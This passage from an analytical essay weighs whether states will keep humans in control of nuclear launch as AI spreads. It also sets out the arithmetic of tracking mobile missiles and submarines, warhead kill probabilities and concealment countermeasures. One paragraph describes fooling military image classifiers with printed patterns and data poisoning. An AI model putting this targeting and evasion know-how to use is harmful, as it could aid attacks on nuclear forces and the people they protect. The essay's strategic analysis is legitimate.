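Su, Wan and colleagues at SIPRI (2025) describe in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* how restraint could weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it. Over the years, operators could stop challenging the machine's suggestions and come to mistake them for their own judgement. Without an agreed definition of human control, a rival would find it hard to say when a country had failed to maintain it. Su and colleagues also expect that governments may change their stated positions as their strategic priorities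 change.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain what AI changes, since presidents have always relied on other people for their warning and their options. If depending on others makes a decision unreal, then nuclear decisions were unreal long before AI. Shanahan's article suggests a reply. When several connected systems use AI, one flawed model can pass its error to the others, and the leader may not know that AI shaped the assessment. A president can at least ask a general how he reached a conclusion. The view therefore depends on comparing officers with software, and it needs more support than evidence that people sometimes trust computers too much.

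### It will break

The most pessimistic forecast has the longest chain of reasoning:

1. AI makes a state's missiles, submarines or command posts easier to find and destroy, or its leaders believe that it does.
2. Those leaders begin to doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike.
3. They come to fear missing a real attack more than they fear reacting to a false alarm.
4. They decide that automatic retaliation is a better remedy than the alternatives, because after an attack their commanders may be dead, cut off or too slow.

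The state then hands some or all of the launch decision to a machine, whatever it has promised.

The third step depends on whether missing an attack or acting on a false alarm would do more harm. A country with secure submarines can still retaliate after the warheads land, even if it missed the warning. A country whose whole force might be destroyed on the ground could lose any chance to respond, so it has reason to accept more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing an attack. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials already worried more about missing an attack, whereas American officials worried first about false alarms.

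Their central claim is that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive automation may look. Advocates of the pessimistic view can use this claim, but it is conditional, and the paper's actual forecast is rather cautious. Horowitz and colleagues expected the known danger of automation bias to make most nuclear-armed states unlikely to automate warning or command any further. They allowed two exceptions. A state might combine people and machines to catch false alarms, which would be an improvement. Or it might fear for its second strike and believe that more automation would deter an attacker. Only the second exception leads towards a broken promise. (They also mention a government with an unusual appetite for risk that automates in order to manage escalation, but think this less likely.)

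They also doubt the first step, if it means that AI will actually make a disarming strike possible. An attacker would have to find and hit every launcher and submarine at nearly the same time, and even a small chance that one weapon survived might deter the attempt. But a government that believes AI has undermined its deterrent, or soon will, may take dangerous precautions even if it is wrong.

Automation is only one of those precautions. Horowitz and colleagues also list keeping weapons on higher alert, giving field commanders advance authority to launch, and adopting a doctrine of striking first. Any of these could make nuclear war more likely, but none would break the Lima promise, because a person would still make the decision. Su and colleagues add that a worried state could build more silos, make its missiles more mobile or adopt launch on warning. The fourth step is a large one because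 a state can be frightened enough to act recklessly and still not automate anything.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, restates the relationship seven years later, arguing that the more confidence states have in their second strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. He describes the evidence about how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems as "nascent, at best". He also argues that people tend to overrate a technology when it is new and may trust it too little as it improves. If so, the worst time for a state to become afraid for its arsenal would be during the early enthusiasm, when its officers were most likely to see AI as a solution.

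The same relationship supports the optimistic forecast for any state whose forces are secure. Sullivan's reasonable person has no motive to automate, but a leader who expects to lose his missiles in the first half-hour might have one. The disagreement over whether the promise will hold is therefore largely about how safe nuclear forces will be.

Other authors expect AI to make nuclear war more likely but do not predict automatic launch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss nuclear weapons as one danger of a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They see three ways AI could weaken deterrence. Fast autonomous weapons could attack command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves. AI-based intelligence could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines. AI in military decision-making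 could raise the chance of a major war, partly by leaving less time to correct mistakes or call the other side.

They describe nuclear powers "inching towards hair-trigger alert" and having to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. The warning is about human leaders, who could start a war by mistake even if every promise of restraint were kept. They argue that a race would make things worse because governments would give less attention to safety and have less time to negotiate. They acknowledge in a footnote that AI could also reduce these risks if developers trained it to be especially reliable or rational.

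The literature contains many warnings and few predictions. The closest it comes to a plan is a 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin, quoted in *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Lowther and McGiffin were recommending a policy rather than predicting one, and Lin wrote in 2025 that there was still no serious proposal to let a computer make the actual decision to launch.

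A chain of four plausible-sounding steps is also less likely than it feels. If each step had, for illustration, a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance. But there are nine nuclear-armed states, and the restraint would fail in an important sense if even one of them completed all four steps.

### Broad restraint is the wrong aim

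The remaining view is that a person should decide on nuclear use, but governments should not keep AI out of the work leading up to that decision. Leaders may have only a few minutes to judge an ambiguous warning. If AI can sort the data faster and expose more false alarms, refusing to use it leaves them with worse information and less time. A general ban would also be impossible to verify, so a country that obeyed one would give up these benefits without knowing whether its rivals were obeying it too.

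Schwartz and Horowitz cite Cox and Williams (2021), among others, for the claim that AI can make early warning more accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Depp and Scharre argue more broadly that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. Scharre also helped write the 2019 paper on why insecure states may automate, and he and Depp warn that improper use of AI could have "world-ending effects". Messmer, in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Chatham House, 2025), also thinks that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better.

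The 2019 paper contains some of the most specific suggestions. Software could help warning officers separate real threats from false cues in large amounts of data. Unmanned aircraft could carry communications if an enemy disabled the satellites, and damaged networks could repair themselves. Better surveillance could reassure a leader that no surprise attack was under way, and a potential attacker who knew he would be seen would have less reason to try one. If that is right, using this technology for warning could calm both sides, even though it frightens a state when a rival uses it to hunt launchers.

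Lin proposes judging each use separately. At one extreme is giving an AI the launch codes, which he considers absurd, and at the other is the auto-complete feature in the word processor of somebody writing a report about nuclear weapons. For everything in between, he lists six conditions that make a use less risky:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies are already pursuing something similar;
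- people have time to review the output;
- they can compare it with a clear right answer;
- the rest of the system can work without it;
- there is an independent way to limit the damage if it fails.

Predictive maintenance, in which software flags parts that are about to fail, does well on this list. Planning a cruise missile's route before a war gives people time to check the result. Recommending a course of action in the middle of a crisis does badly on nearly every item. Early warning, which supporters of this view mention most often, does not do very well either, because the stakes are enormous and the time for review is short.

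Lin's own example shows the difficulty. In November 1979 a training tape somehow ended up running on a live American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so an AI that combined every sensor reading would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Only someone who looked beyond that data could have discovered the mistake. AI may still reduce other false alarms, such as those caused by a single faulty sensor, but this case suggests keeping people who can check warnings by other means.

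He also suggests uses that would strengthen human control. AI could help monitor whether people with access to nuclear weapons remain reliable and flag concerns for a human reviewer. It could also confirm their identity from patterns such as the way they walk.

US Strategic Command has adopted much of this position. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan quotes this testimony but, in the same article, finds no evidence that any state intends to put AI into its formal nuclear decision procedures. Both statements can be true only if the command's new tools fall outside those procedures. Cotton also saw risks, and Saltini and Pan quote him calling for research into cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the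 indirect use of AI in nuclear decisions.

His word "accelerate" matters because software that delivers an assessment three minutes sooner may not give the president three more minutes to decide. The military could instead expect an answer three minutes sooner. The case for AI in warning assumes that the president would use the extra time to consult more people.

Among conservatives, Peters, a leading advocate of AI in nuclear forces, wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to understand how a conflict might escalate (*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Heritage Foundation, 2026). But he thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. His position is close to the Lima line, though he wants to protect more than the final order. Lin would go further. He prefers terms such as "meaningful human control",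 which at least direct attention to what the human is supposed to do.

### Five questions on which the views part

The table sets out the answer that each view needs if it is to be right.

| Question | It will hold | It will lose its substance | It will break | Protect only the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI help find hidden forces? | Not well enough to alarm their owners | Either answer will do | Yes, or their owners think so | Not well enough to outweigh the benefits of better warning |
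| Can an attacker destroy what it finds? | Not all of it | Either answer will do | Enough to make retaliation doubtful, or their owners think so | Not all of it |
| How do threatened states respond? | With more or better-hidden weapons, or higher alert, while people still decide | With faster decisions that lean on AI | By automating retaliation | With better warning and stronger communications |
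| Does the human decision stay real? | A person must at least give the order | No | Either answer will do | Yes; the leader can question the AI and reject its advice |
| Can anyone check a promise? | Helpful, but unnecessary while nobody wants to break it | Not as governments have worded it | No, or not in time to reassure a frightened rival | Not a broad one; self-interest protects the narrow one |

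Finding a missile launcher and destroying it are separate questions because the launcher can move. Horowitz and colleagues quote an article on the difference between locating a launcher in the Siberian forest and hitting it before it fires or hides again. If AI improved only the search, most of the force might still survive an attack. Its owner might be frightened anyway, so the answers to the first two questions don't determine the answer to the third.

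The answers can also differ between countries. The United States, with its submarines, could keep humans formally in charge of the decision to launch while their judgment gradually came to matter less, and a state with a small, exposed arsenal could automate its retaliation. The optimistic view and the case for using AI in warning could both be right if nuclear forces stay hard to destroy and leaders can still reject what the software recommends.

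The authors agree that verification would be difficult but disagree about what to do. Sullivan observes that algorithms are harder to count than warheads. Lin argues that even intrusive inspections would not work, because an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a determined government could disguise that code. He concludes that countries should limit their own risky uses without waiting for an agreement. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Saltini and Pan prefer a numerical safety goal, partly because they think specific prohibitions would be very hard to verify, although a rival would then need some way to check the number.

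## Whether AI surveillance can find mobile missiles and submarines

A government that is confident its hidden weapons would survive an attack has little reason to automate the launch decision. Those weapons are mostly on trucks and in submarines. AI could help an enemy search for both, but seawater blocks most of the signals that satellites use on land, so the two searches have to be assessed separately.

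### How a missile on a truck survives

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, used published photographs to estimate the size of China's DF-31 launcher. Li put it at 18 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and about 56 tonnes with its missile. That is close to the limit for ordinary Chinese roads, and Li suspected that the designers had given up some range and explosive power to stay within it. The launcher can therefore travel among other heavy vehicles on public roads.

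Crews can use this freedom to leave their base in a crisis and keep moving, so that a warhead aimed at their last known position lands in the wrong place. They can also move the missile in peacetime, preferably under cloud, and hide it somewhere new.

Li calculated how much protection constant movement gives a launcher. He assumed that the United States knows the launcher's location when it fires a missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. The missile takes 14 minutes to arrive, and in that time a launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel about 9 kilometres in any direction. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, so each warhead covers almost 6 kilometres of road. At China's average road density, the attacker needs 8 warheads to cover every road the launcher could have reached, and about 16 where the roads are very dense. At 20 km/h the numbers fall to 2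 and 4. At 90 km/h, which would be difficult for such a heavy vehicle, they rise to 40 and 80.

Li expected China to have about twenty of these missiles. The United States then had 1,632 submarine warheads of the relevant type, so it had enough for even the highest number. He concluded that movement alone would not save the launchers if the attacker knew where they were when it fired, so they had to stay off the target list.

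Seventeen years later, he and his colleague Wu Riqiang reached a similar conclusion about the whole Chinese arsenal. *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (Li and Wu, 2024) compares about 5,244 American warheads with 500 Chinese ones and argues that changing either number by half would make little difference to how many Chinese weapons survived. American intelligence matters more than the number of American warheads, so better surveillance worries Chinese planners.

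### What AI adds to the search

Optical satellites take sharp pictures but need daylight and clear skies. Infrared sensors work at night, though thick cloud blocks them too. Radar works in any weather and has two main modes. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed picture of stationary objects. Moving-target radar uses the Doppler effect, the small change in frequency when a wave bounces off something moving towards or away from the sensor. It filters out the stationary background and shows moving vehicles. When a launcher parks, it disappears from the moving-target image, and an operator has to switch to synthetic aperture radar to find it again.

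AI can help at several points in this work. The most familiar use is recognition, where a classifier can check far more pictures for launchers than a team of analysts could. AI can also compare different kinds of evidence. A faint radio transmission, a warm engine and a long vehicle on a radar track may each mean little alone, but software can estimate how likely it is that all three came from the same launcher.

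Software can also learn a missile brigade's routines. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that commercial satellites now provide high-resolution images every day. Daily images are far too infrequent to follow a truck, but over many months they could show which gate the brigade uses, which support vehicles leave first and which roads the launchers usually take.

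The remaining task is deciding where to look next. Discoverer II, an American radar programme of the late 1990s, was meant to do this by predicting vehicles' movements. As Li describes it, the software would estimate a vehicle's speed and project its position along the road. At each junction, it would put a possible track on every road leading out. If the vehicle vanished, the system would mark the place as a hiding site. Ten junctions with two exits each would produce 1,024 possible routes. Software that had learned the brigade's habits could rank these routes and send the next satellite to the likeliest one.

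The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think improvements like these have made it harder than ever to hide mobile forces, though they accept that finding them "remains a major challenge". In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief from the Belfer Center, they recall that the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. They argue that the United States could now search with better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and send the results to commanders much faster.

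Listing these tools is easier than showing that together they can track a whole missile force. An unsigned research proposal, the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), said that nobody had comprehensively described how several kinds of sensor could follow targets over time and in all conditions. Two simple calculations show why such tracking is difficult.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

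Suppose a satellite loses sight of a launcher moving at 40 km/h. After 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was last seen, a circle of about 1,257 square kilometres. After 5 minutes, it could have travelled only 3.3 kilometres, and the circle would be about 35 square kilometres.

The gap between looks is six times as long, but the area is 36 times as large, because the circle's radius grows in proportion to time and its area grows with the square of the radius. A satellite network that halves the gap therefore cuts the area to a quarter.

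A heavy launcher usually stays on roads, so the searcher can ignore most of the land inside the circle. The last column below uses Li's average for China, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre.

| Time unseen | Greatest distance at 40 km/h | Area | Road to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 6 km |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 53 km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 sq km | 214 km |
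| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,027 sq km | 855 km |

The amount of road to search still grows with the square of the time gap, because a bigger circle contains more junctions and side roads. On a single mountain road without junctions, it would grow much more slowly, to about 7 kilometres after 5 minutes and 40 after half an hour. Bends, steep hills and bridges too weak for 56 tonnes reduce the search area further. But mountain roads also have tunnels, and a launcher may stay in one for days.

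The delay also affects how many weapons an attacker needs. Li's calculation assumes that the attacker sees the launcher at the moment the attacker fires, and gives about 8 warheads per launcher. If the sighting is already 5 minutes old, the launcher has 19 minutes to move before the warhead arrives, and the number rises to about 15. If the sighting is 30 minutes old, it rises to about 80. For twenty launchers, the total goes from about 300 warheads with a 5-minute delay to 1,600 with a 30-minute delay, which is nearly all the American warheads of that type in 2007. Faster satellites and software could therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads needed, even without continuous tracking.

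The Pentagon has long wanted to find mobile targets. An earlier satellite radar programme failed to materialise, according to Trajectory Magazine's *DoD Seeks Better Mobile Target Intel*. Lettre, a defence official quoted in the article, wanted a network of satellites and aircraft able "to stare or to rapidly revisit" any region of interest.

### Telling launchers from trucks

The second calculation estimates false alerts in a hypothetical country with 100 launchers and 10,000 trucks that look similar from above. If a classifier detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the trucks, it produces 95 correct alerts and 100 false ones. The false alerts outnumber the correct ones because there are so many more trucks than launchers. With 100,000 similar trucks, the same classifier would wrongly flag 1,000.

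A second sensor can help, but the result depends on how analysts combine the two. Suppose the second sensor is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If analysts accept only vehicles that both sensors flag, the list shrinks to about 90 launchers and one truck, and misses about ten launchers. If they accept any vehicle that either sensor flags, the list will probably include every launcher, but also about 199 trucks.

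An intelligence officer who wants to know roughly where a missile brigade is can use a list that misses some launchers or includes some ordinary trucks. A leader considering a disarming strike needs a more accurate list, because each missed launcher might destroy a city and each extra truck might use up a dozen warheads. If one sensor detects 95 per cent of launchers and its misses are independent, the chance of finding all 100 launchers in a single pass is less than 1 per cent.

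Different sensors' mistakes are rarely independent. A metal shed hides a vehicle from both a camera and a radar, and a good decoy may fool both. Repeated observation over a longer period would improve the list, but the launchers could be moving during that time.

Even a classifier that correctly identified every missile launcher might not show which ones carried nuclear weapons. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), North Korea has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

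### What a radar satellite cannot see

In a detailed published test of one proposed search system, Li modelled a network of 21 American radar satellites orbiting at 1,000 kilometres, based on plans from the early 2000s. Each could detect a launcher up to 2,800 kilometres away and watch a given place for about 13 minutes before handing over to the next. In theory, this gave nearly continuous coverage. Li then examined how the network would perform on actual roads.

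Roadside objects block the view when the satellite is low in the sky. A row of three-storey buildings three metres from the launcher hides it until the satellite is 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also has a blind area almost directly below the satellite, where the ground reflects too strongly. Given these two limits, Li estimated that the radar had less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher. The chance was slightly above one in four on a road between 45-degree hillsides and almost zero on a road lined with leafy trees.

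A launcher travelling almost at right angles to the radar beam looks stationary, because the Doppler effect depends on speed towards or away from the satellite. At 20 km/h on a straight road, this lasts between 36 and 100 seconds, during which the launcher covers 200 to 560 metres. It can also happen when the launcher turns. If the turn is at a busy junction, the radar picks up several vehicles afterwards, and it may be unclear which one was the launcher.

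Finally, China could put a simple flat-sided cover over the launcher to deflect radar waves away from the satellite. A fiftyfold cut in the reflection would reduce the detection range from 2,800 to 1,310 kilometres. Each satellite would cover much less ground, so the network would need 200 satellites instead of 21. With the best cover theoretically possible, it would need 2,139.

AI could ease some of these problems. Software might recognise the launcher again after a busy junction by its length, speed or radar reflection. It might also predict when a satellite will have a clear view between two buildings. But it can't find a launcher behind a row of trees if no signal from the launcher has reached the satellite. Defeating the flat-sided cover takes more satellites or more powerful radars, although mass production has made satellites much cheaper since Li wrote.

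In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald reached a similar judgement with a more complete model. He designed several satellite networks and ran repeated random simulations of how often they would detect launchers. He modelled how the searcher's uncertainty grew between sightings, then planned attacks that covered the uncertain area with warheads. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, the launchers' owner could defeat the network with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. MacDonald thought radar satellites were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

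The American record up to 2024 gave some support to that view. Congress ended Discoverer II in 2000 because of doubts about its cost and schedule, and its successor never reached orbit. Aircraft can carry the same kind of radar, and the technology is more mature, but they may have to enter defended airspace to use it. Li and Wu reported in 2024 that the United States had revived the satellite project, with the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office among those involved, and that a prototype might fly in about a year. Renewed spending shows that the Pentagon still wants to track vehicles from space, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem of detecting them under trees.

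### How much of China's force would survive

Some studies estimate how many weapons would survive a first strike without modeling tracking in detail. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. China seems to have accepted this, and he concluded that its standard for effective deterrence was very low.

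That history weakens the prediction that better surveillance will drive states to automate. On Wu's figures, China lived for decades with a force that might not have survived a first strike. A government that accepted this in 2000 may not rush to automate when a new satellite makes the odds somewhat worse. But China has since built hundreds of silos, which suggests that it may now want a more survivable force.

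CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after the Israeli attack on Iran in June 2025, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and 2035. Missiles in silos do worst because silos are easy to find, and only two or three would survive in the 2035 case. Very few mobile missiles would survive a surprise attack in peacetime, when most are in known garrisons. If China had already dispersed them on high alert, at most 22 launchers would survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

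CSIS assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and takes its detection probabilities from Wu's earlier study, so its figures cannot be evidence that AI will find the launchers. Alert status makes a large difference in the model. An attacker doesn't need advanced AI to watch a garrison, because a garrison doesn't move. CSIS also warns that a real attack would be much harder than the modeled one. The United States would want to keep about half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and could not count on flying freely over China to hunt for launchers.

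Israel did have that freedom over much of Iran. It says it destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, about a third of the force, after years of spying and after smuggling drones into the country. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the waves that followed. This was a great success for a conventional war, but an attacker that destroyed a third of a nuclear-armed state's launchers would still face the other two-thirds.

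CSIS pairs this campaign with Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases, in which small drones flew out of cargo trucks and hit about 40 aircraft. Neither case provides much evidence about tracking from space, because the bombers were standing in the open and the Israelis depended heavily on agents inside Iran. But both show that an attacker may find weapons in ways that a model of satellite coverage leaves out.

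A country's size also affects how easily its mobile missiles can be found. Lieber and Press analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's road network, and found its mobile missiles very exposed. As Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88*, they admit in a footnote that this result cannot be applied directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. He agrees with them about the trend, but thinks their article may give readers a somewhat exaggerated idea of how vulnerable mobile launchers are. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimates that about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive. Even the lower figure is fifteen times what CSIS expects China to have left in the 2030s.

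### Why the ocean is different

Radar waves barely penetrate seawater, and light fades within a couple of hundred metres even in the clearest ocean. A satellite can photograph a submarine in port and as it leaves, but once the submarine dives, searchers have to rely mainly on sound.

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick out the steady tones of a submarine's pumps, gears and propeller from the noise of waves, animals and ships. During the Cold War the United States laid chains of these microphones on the seabed, called the Sound Surveillance System, which could at first detect noisy Soviet submarines across an entire ocean. Li and Wu describe how the system's range shrank as the submarines became quieter. The US Navy then placed upward-facing sensors in narrow passages, where even a very quiet submarine has to pass close to them.

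AI suits part of this work. A program can monitor thousands of microphones at once and learn to recognize the sounds of fishing boats and whales. It can also find a faint tone by averaging over a longer recording. But averaging four times as much sound only about doubles the contrast between a steady tone and random noise, and a submarine may change speed or depth before the recording is long enough. Navies also have few recordings of newly built submarines to train the program on.

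Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect a submarine that makes no noise. But the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back. In open water without reflections, doubling the distance cuts the echo's intensity to a sixteenth. The pulse also alerts the submarine's crew to the search, usually before the searcher hears any echo.

Other methods detect physical traces of a submarine. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine leaves a wake. Aircraft can also shine lasers into the sea. The magnetic effect falls to about an eighth when the distance doubles, and waves and currents soon hide the faint wake of a deep submarine. Better software can separate a weak signal from background noise, but below a certain strength, an empty sea could produce the same reading.

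Drones could also help, because they can carry sensors closer to their targets. Li and Wu mention the Sea Hunter, an American surface vessel that can operate by itself for three months, and a large underwater drone meant to run for 70 days or more. Such craft could patrol a strait or follow a submarine out of port without risking a crew.

The revisit calculation shows why underwater drones would struggle in open water. A submarine moving quietly at 10 km/h is slower than a truck, but the searcher may lose it for a whole day. By then it could be anywhere in about 181,000 square kilometres. A drone that also moves at 10 km/h and can hear the submarine from 5 kilometres away would sweep about 2,400 square kilometres in a day. About 75 such drones could cover the original area in a day, but by then the area would have grown to four times its size. Underwater drones also communicate slowly by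 sound, or have to come up to use radio, so the report of a contact may arrive late.

The search is much easier if it starts from a known point. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. A trailing submarine waits near the enemy's port and follows the missile submarine from a distance at which it can hear without being heard, so it has to be the quieter of the two. Ludvik objects that this evidence is old. Outsiders cannot say how vulnerable modern submarines are because information about them and the means of hunting them is secret.

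China's submarines are probably easier to find than those of the other large powers. Li and Wu cite a 2009 American naval chart that shows the Type 094, China's main missile submarine, as noisier than a Soviet model from the Cold War. CSIS calls it "two magnitudes noisier" than its American and Russian counterparts. If that means a hundred times the sound power, and the sound spreads evenly, a listener could hear it from ten times as far away.

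Geography makes this worse, because Chinese submarines can reach the open Pacific only through straits between islands that the United States and its allies control. They could stay in protected waters near home, but from there even their newest missile can reach little of the American mainland beyond the northwest. China is working on quieter submarines. Li and Wu expect that these will eventually escape long-range detection, but that seabed sensors will still detect them when they pass directly overhead.

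An American or British submarine that leaves port for a wide, deep ocean is much harder to find. One breakthrough in AI would not make it as easy to find as a Type 094 in a strait.

### How AI helps the side that hides

The owner of the launchers can use AI too. The same satellite predictions that guide a search can show a crew when to move and which roads will be out of view. Li suggested that crews could avoid the radar by driving only in certain directions, but in 2007 he doubted that China could predict the satellites' orbits accurately enough. Better computing and tracking of objects in space would make those predictions easier.

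Decoys increase the number of weapons an attacker needs. If a country with 100 launchers builds 900 convincing copies, an attacker who finds all 1,000 vehicles but can't tell which are real needs ten times as many weapons as one who can. The decoys don't have to fool a classifier every time, because the attacker must be confident about nearly all the vehicles at once.

Another method exploits how classifiers learn. A program identifies an object by patterns in the image, which may not be the features a person would use. Researchers have shown that a printed pattern on or around a car can make software miss the car in an aerial photograph, though a human analyst would see it at once. The hider might also interfere with the training through data poisoning, which usually means slipping misleading examples into the data. A military can do something similar openly, because an enemy's classifier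 learns partly from what satellites observe in peacetime. If launchers travel under one kind of cover for years and switch to another in a war, the program will have learned the wrong appearance.

These tricks have limits. A pattern that fools one image-recognition program may not fool a radar, and the hider seldom knows which software the enemy uses. Long observation can also expose decoys, because real launchers have guards, fuel trucks and radio traffic. A program that monitors a site for months might detect that nobody ever services half the vehicles. Making decoys behave realistically takes money and people. AI could help the hider by planning false movements and generating false radio traffic, while the searcher's AI looks for signs that the activity is staged.

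Allison and Herzog try to express such a race as a formula, though they study the detection of secret weapons programmes, not launchers. Their "Relative Advantage Index" is the hiders' capability minus the detectors' capability. They set it today at 20 minus 50, or −30, which puts the detectors ahead. In their scenarios, AI then improves concealment quickly and smoothly, while detection improves in occasional jumps after a crisis. The starting values are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog do not offer the index as a forecast.

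Their reason for expecting detection to lag does not apply well to missiles. They have in mind international inspectors with small budgets and slow procedures, but rich military and intelligence services search for launchers, and they benefit directly from commercial progress in satellites and image recognition. Their argument about uncertainty is more useful. When both sides improve quickly, neither can be sure who is ahead, and forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

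### What each side has to show

The claim that AI has made hidden forces vulnerable requires evidence that a searcher can locate nearly all of them at once and track them until weapons arrive. High scores on test images and success in tracking one vehicle are weak evidence of this. The strongest evidence would be a large exercise against crews who used forests, tunnels and decoys and knew someone was looking for them. No public study described here demonstrates this ability against Russian or Chinese forces. The claim is most convincing for small countries, missiles still in their garrisons and noisy submarines that must pass through a strait.

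Those who think concealment will survive also need to show that crews can evade several detection methods at once and practise doing so. Li and MacDonald tested countermeasures against radar satellites, but a radio message, a supply truck or an informer may still reveal a launcher hidden under trees, and AI is useful for putting such clues together. Defenders of concealment also need to explain how a force would leave its garrisons in time, since hiding places don't protect launchers that are still at base when the attack begins.

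Much of the best evidence on both sides is secret. A country with mobile launchers cannot see its enemy's target list, so its leaders may become frightened long before the list is accurate, or remain calm after it is nearly complete.

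## Whether better guidance and targeting can destroy what is found

An attacker who has found a nuclear missile still has to get a weapon close enough to destroy it. AI helps much more with this when the missile is on a truck than when it is in a silo. A silo of thick concrete and steel can survive a nuclear explosion a few hundred metres away, so the attacker needs great accuracy. A launcher on a truck is easy to destroy, but it may have driven off before the weapon arrives.

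### How a weapon finds its target

A ballistic missile steers mainly in the first few minutes, while its engines burn, and its warheads then fall freely to their targets. Inertial guidance measures the missile's accelerations and rotations and adds them up to work out its position and speed. Nobody can jam it, because it needs no outside signal, but small errors build up. At intercontinental range, an error of one metre per second when the engines stop can move the point of impact by several kilometres.

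Stellar guidance corrects some of that error. Above the atmosphere, a sensor sights a known star, and the computer compares the star's actual direction with the expected one. This is most useful for missiles fired from submarines, whose crews may not know exactly where they are at launch.

Satellite navigation systems such as GPS work out a position from the timing of radio signals. Many bombs and cruise missiles use them all the way to the target. Designers of nuclear missiles are reluctant to depend on them in flight, since an enemy could jam the signals or attack the satellites. But satellite navigation can help before launch. According to Lieber and Press, GPS and similar systems fixed submarines' launch positions so precisely that their missiles became more accurate than land-based ones.

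Some weapons also carry a terminal seeker, which is a radar, camera or infrared sensor that finds the target and guides the last part of the flight. A data link lets a controller send new coordinates on the way. Both suit drones and cruise missiles, which can turn in flight. They are less suited to intercontinental warheads, which come down at about seven kilometres per second, surrounded by hot gas. American warheads of this kind cannot change targets after release.

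### What AI adds

Weapons used scene matching long before modern machine learning. In the 1980s, the Tomahawk cruise missile compared the ground beneath it with a stored map, and the Pershing II ballistic missile did something similar with radar. Their computers compared images fairly mechanically, so snow or bomb damage could cause matching errors. A neural network trained on many views of similar places handles such changes better.

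Target recognition is a larger step, because a seeker that can distinguish a missile launcher from a fuel truck does not need exact coordinates. It can search a small area and steer towards the launcher. Software can also replan a cruise missile's route when an unexpected air-defence radar switches on, and it can assign weapons to targets. Ten weapons can be matched one-to-one with ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways, and the best match may change whenever a weapon fails or a target moves. Mathematicians solved simple versions of this problem in the 1950s, so here too AI extends older methods.

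Almost none of this makes a falling warhead more likely to destroy a silo. The silo's coordinates have been known for years, and the warhead has no seeker that could use better image recognition.

### The chance of destroying a hardened target

Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. They compare it with the lethal radius (LR), the distance within which the warhead destroys the target. For a single warhead that works properly, the standard formula is:

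P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

P is the chance of destroying the target. The formula assumes that misses scatter symmetrically around the aim point, following a bell curve in each direction. Half the warheads then land more than one CEP away, one in 16 more than two, and one in 512 more than three. If the CEP equals the lethal radius, P is 0.5, and halving the CEP raises it to 0.94.

Increasing a warhead's explosive power is a poor substitute for improving its accuracy, because the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power. Matching the effect of halving a missile's miss distance would take a warhead about eight times as powerful.

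Missiles also fail. If 80 per cent work, the 0.94 probability of destroying a target falls to 0.75, and a second independent warhead brings it back to about 0.94. The table applies these figures to 200 targets. Every case from the third row on assumes a CEP of half the lethal radius and 80 per cent reliability.

| Attack | Chance of destroying each target | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|
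| One perfectly reliable warhead, CEP equal to LR | 50% | 100 |
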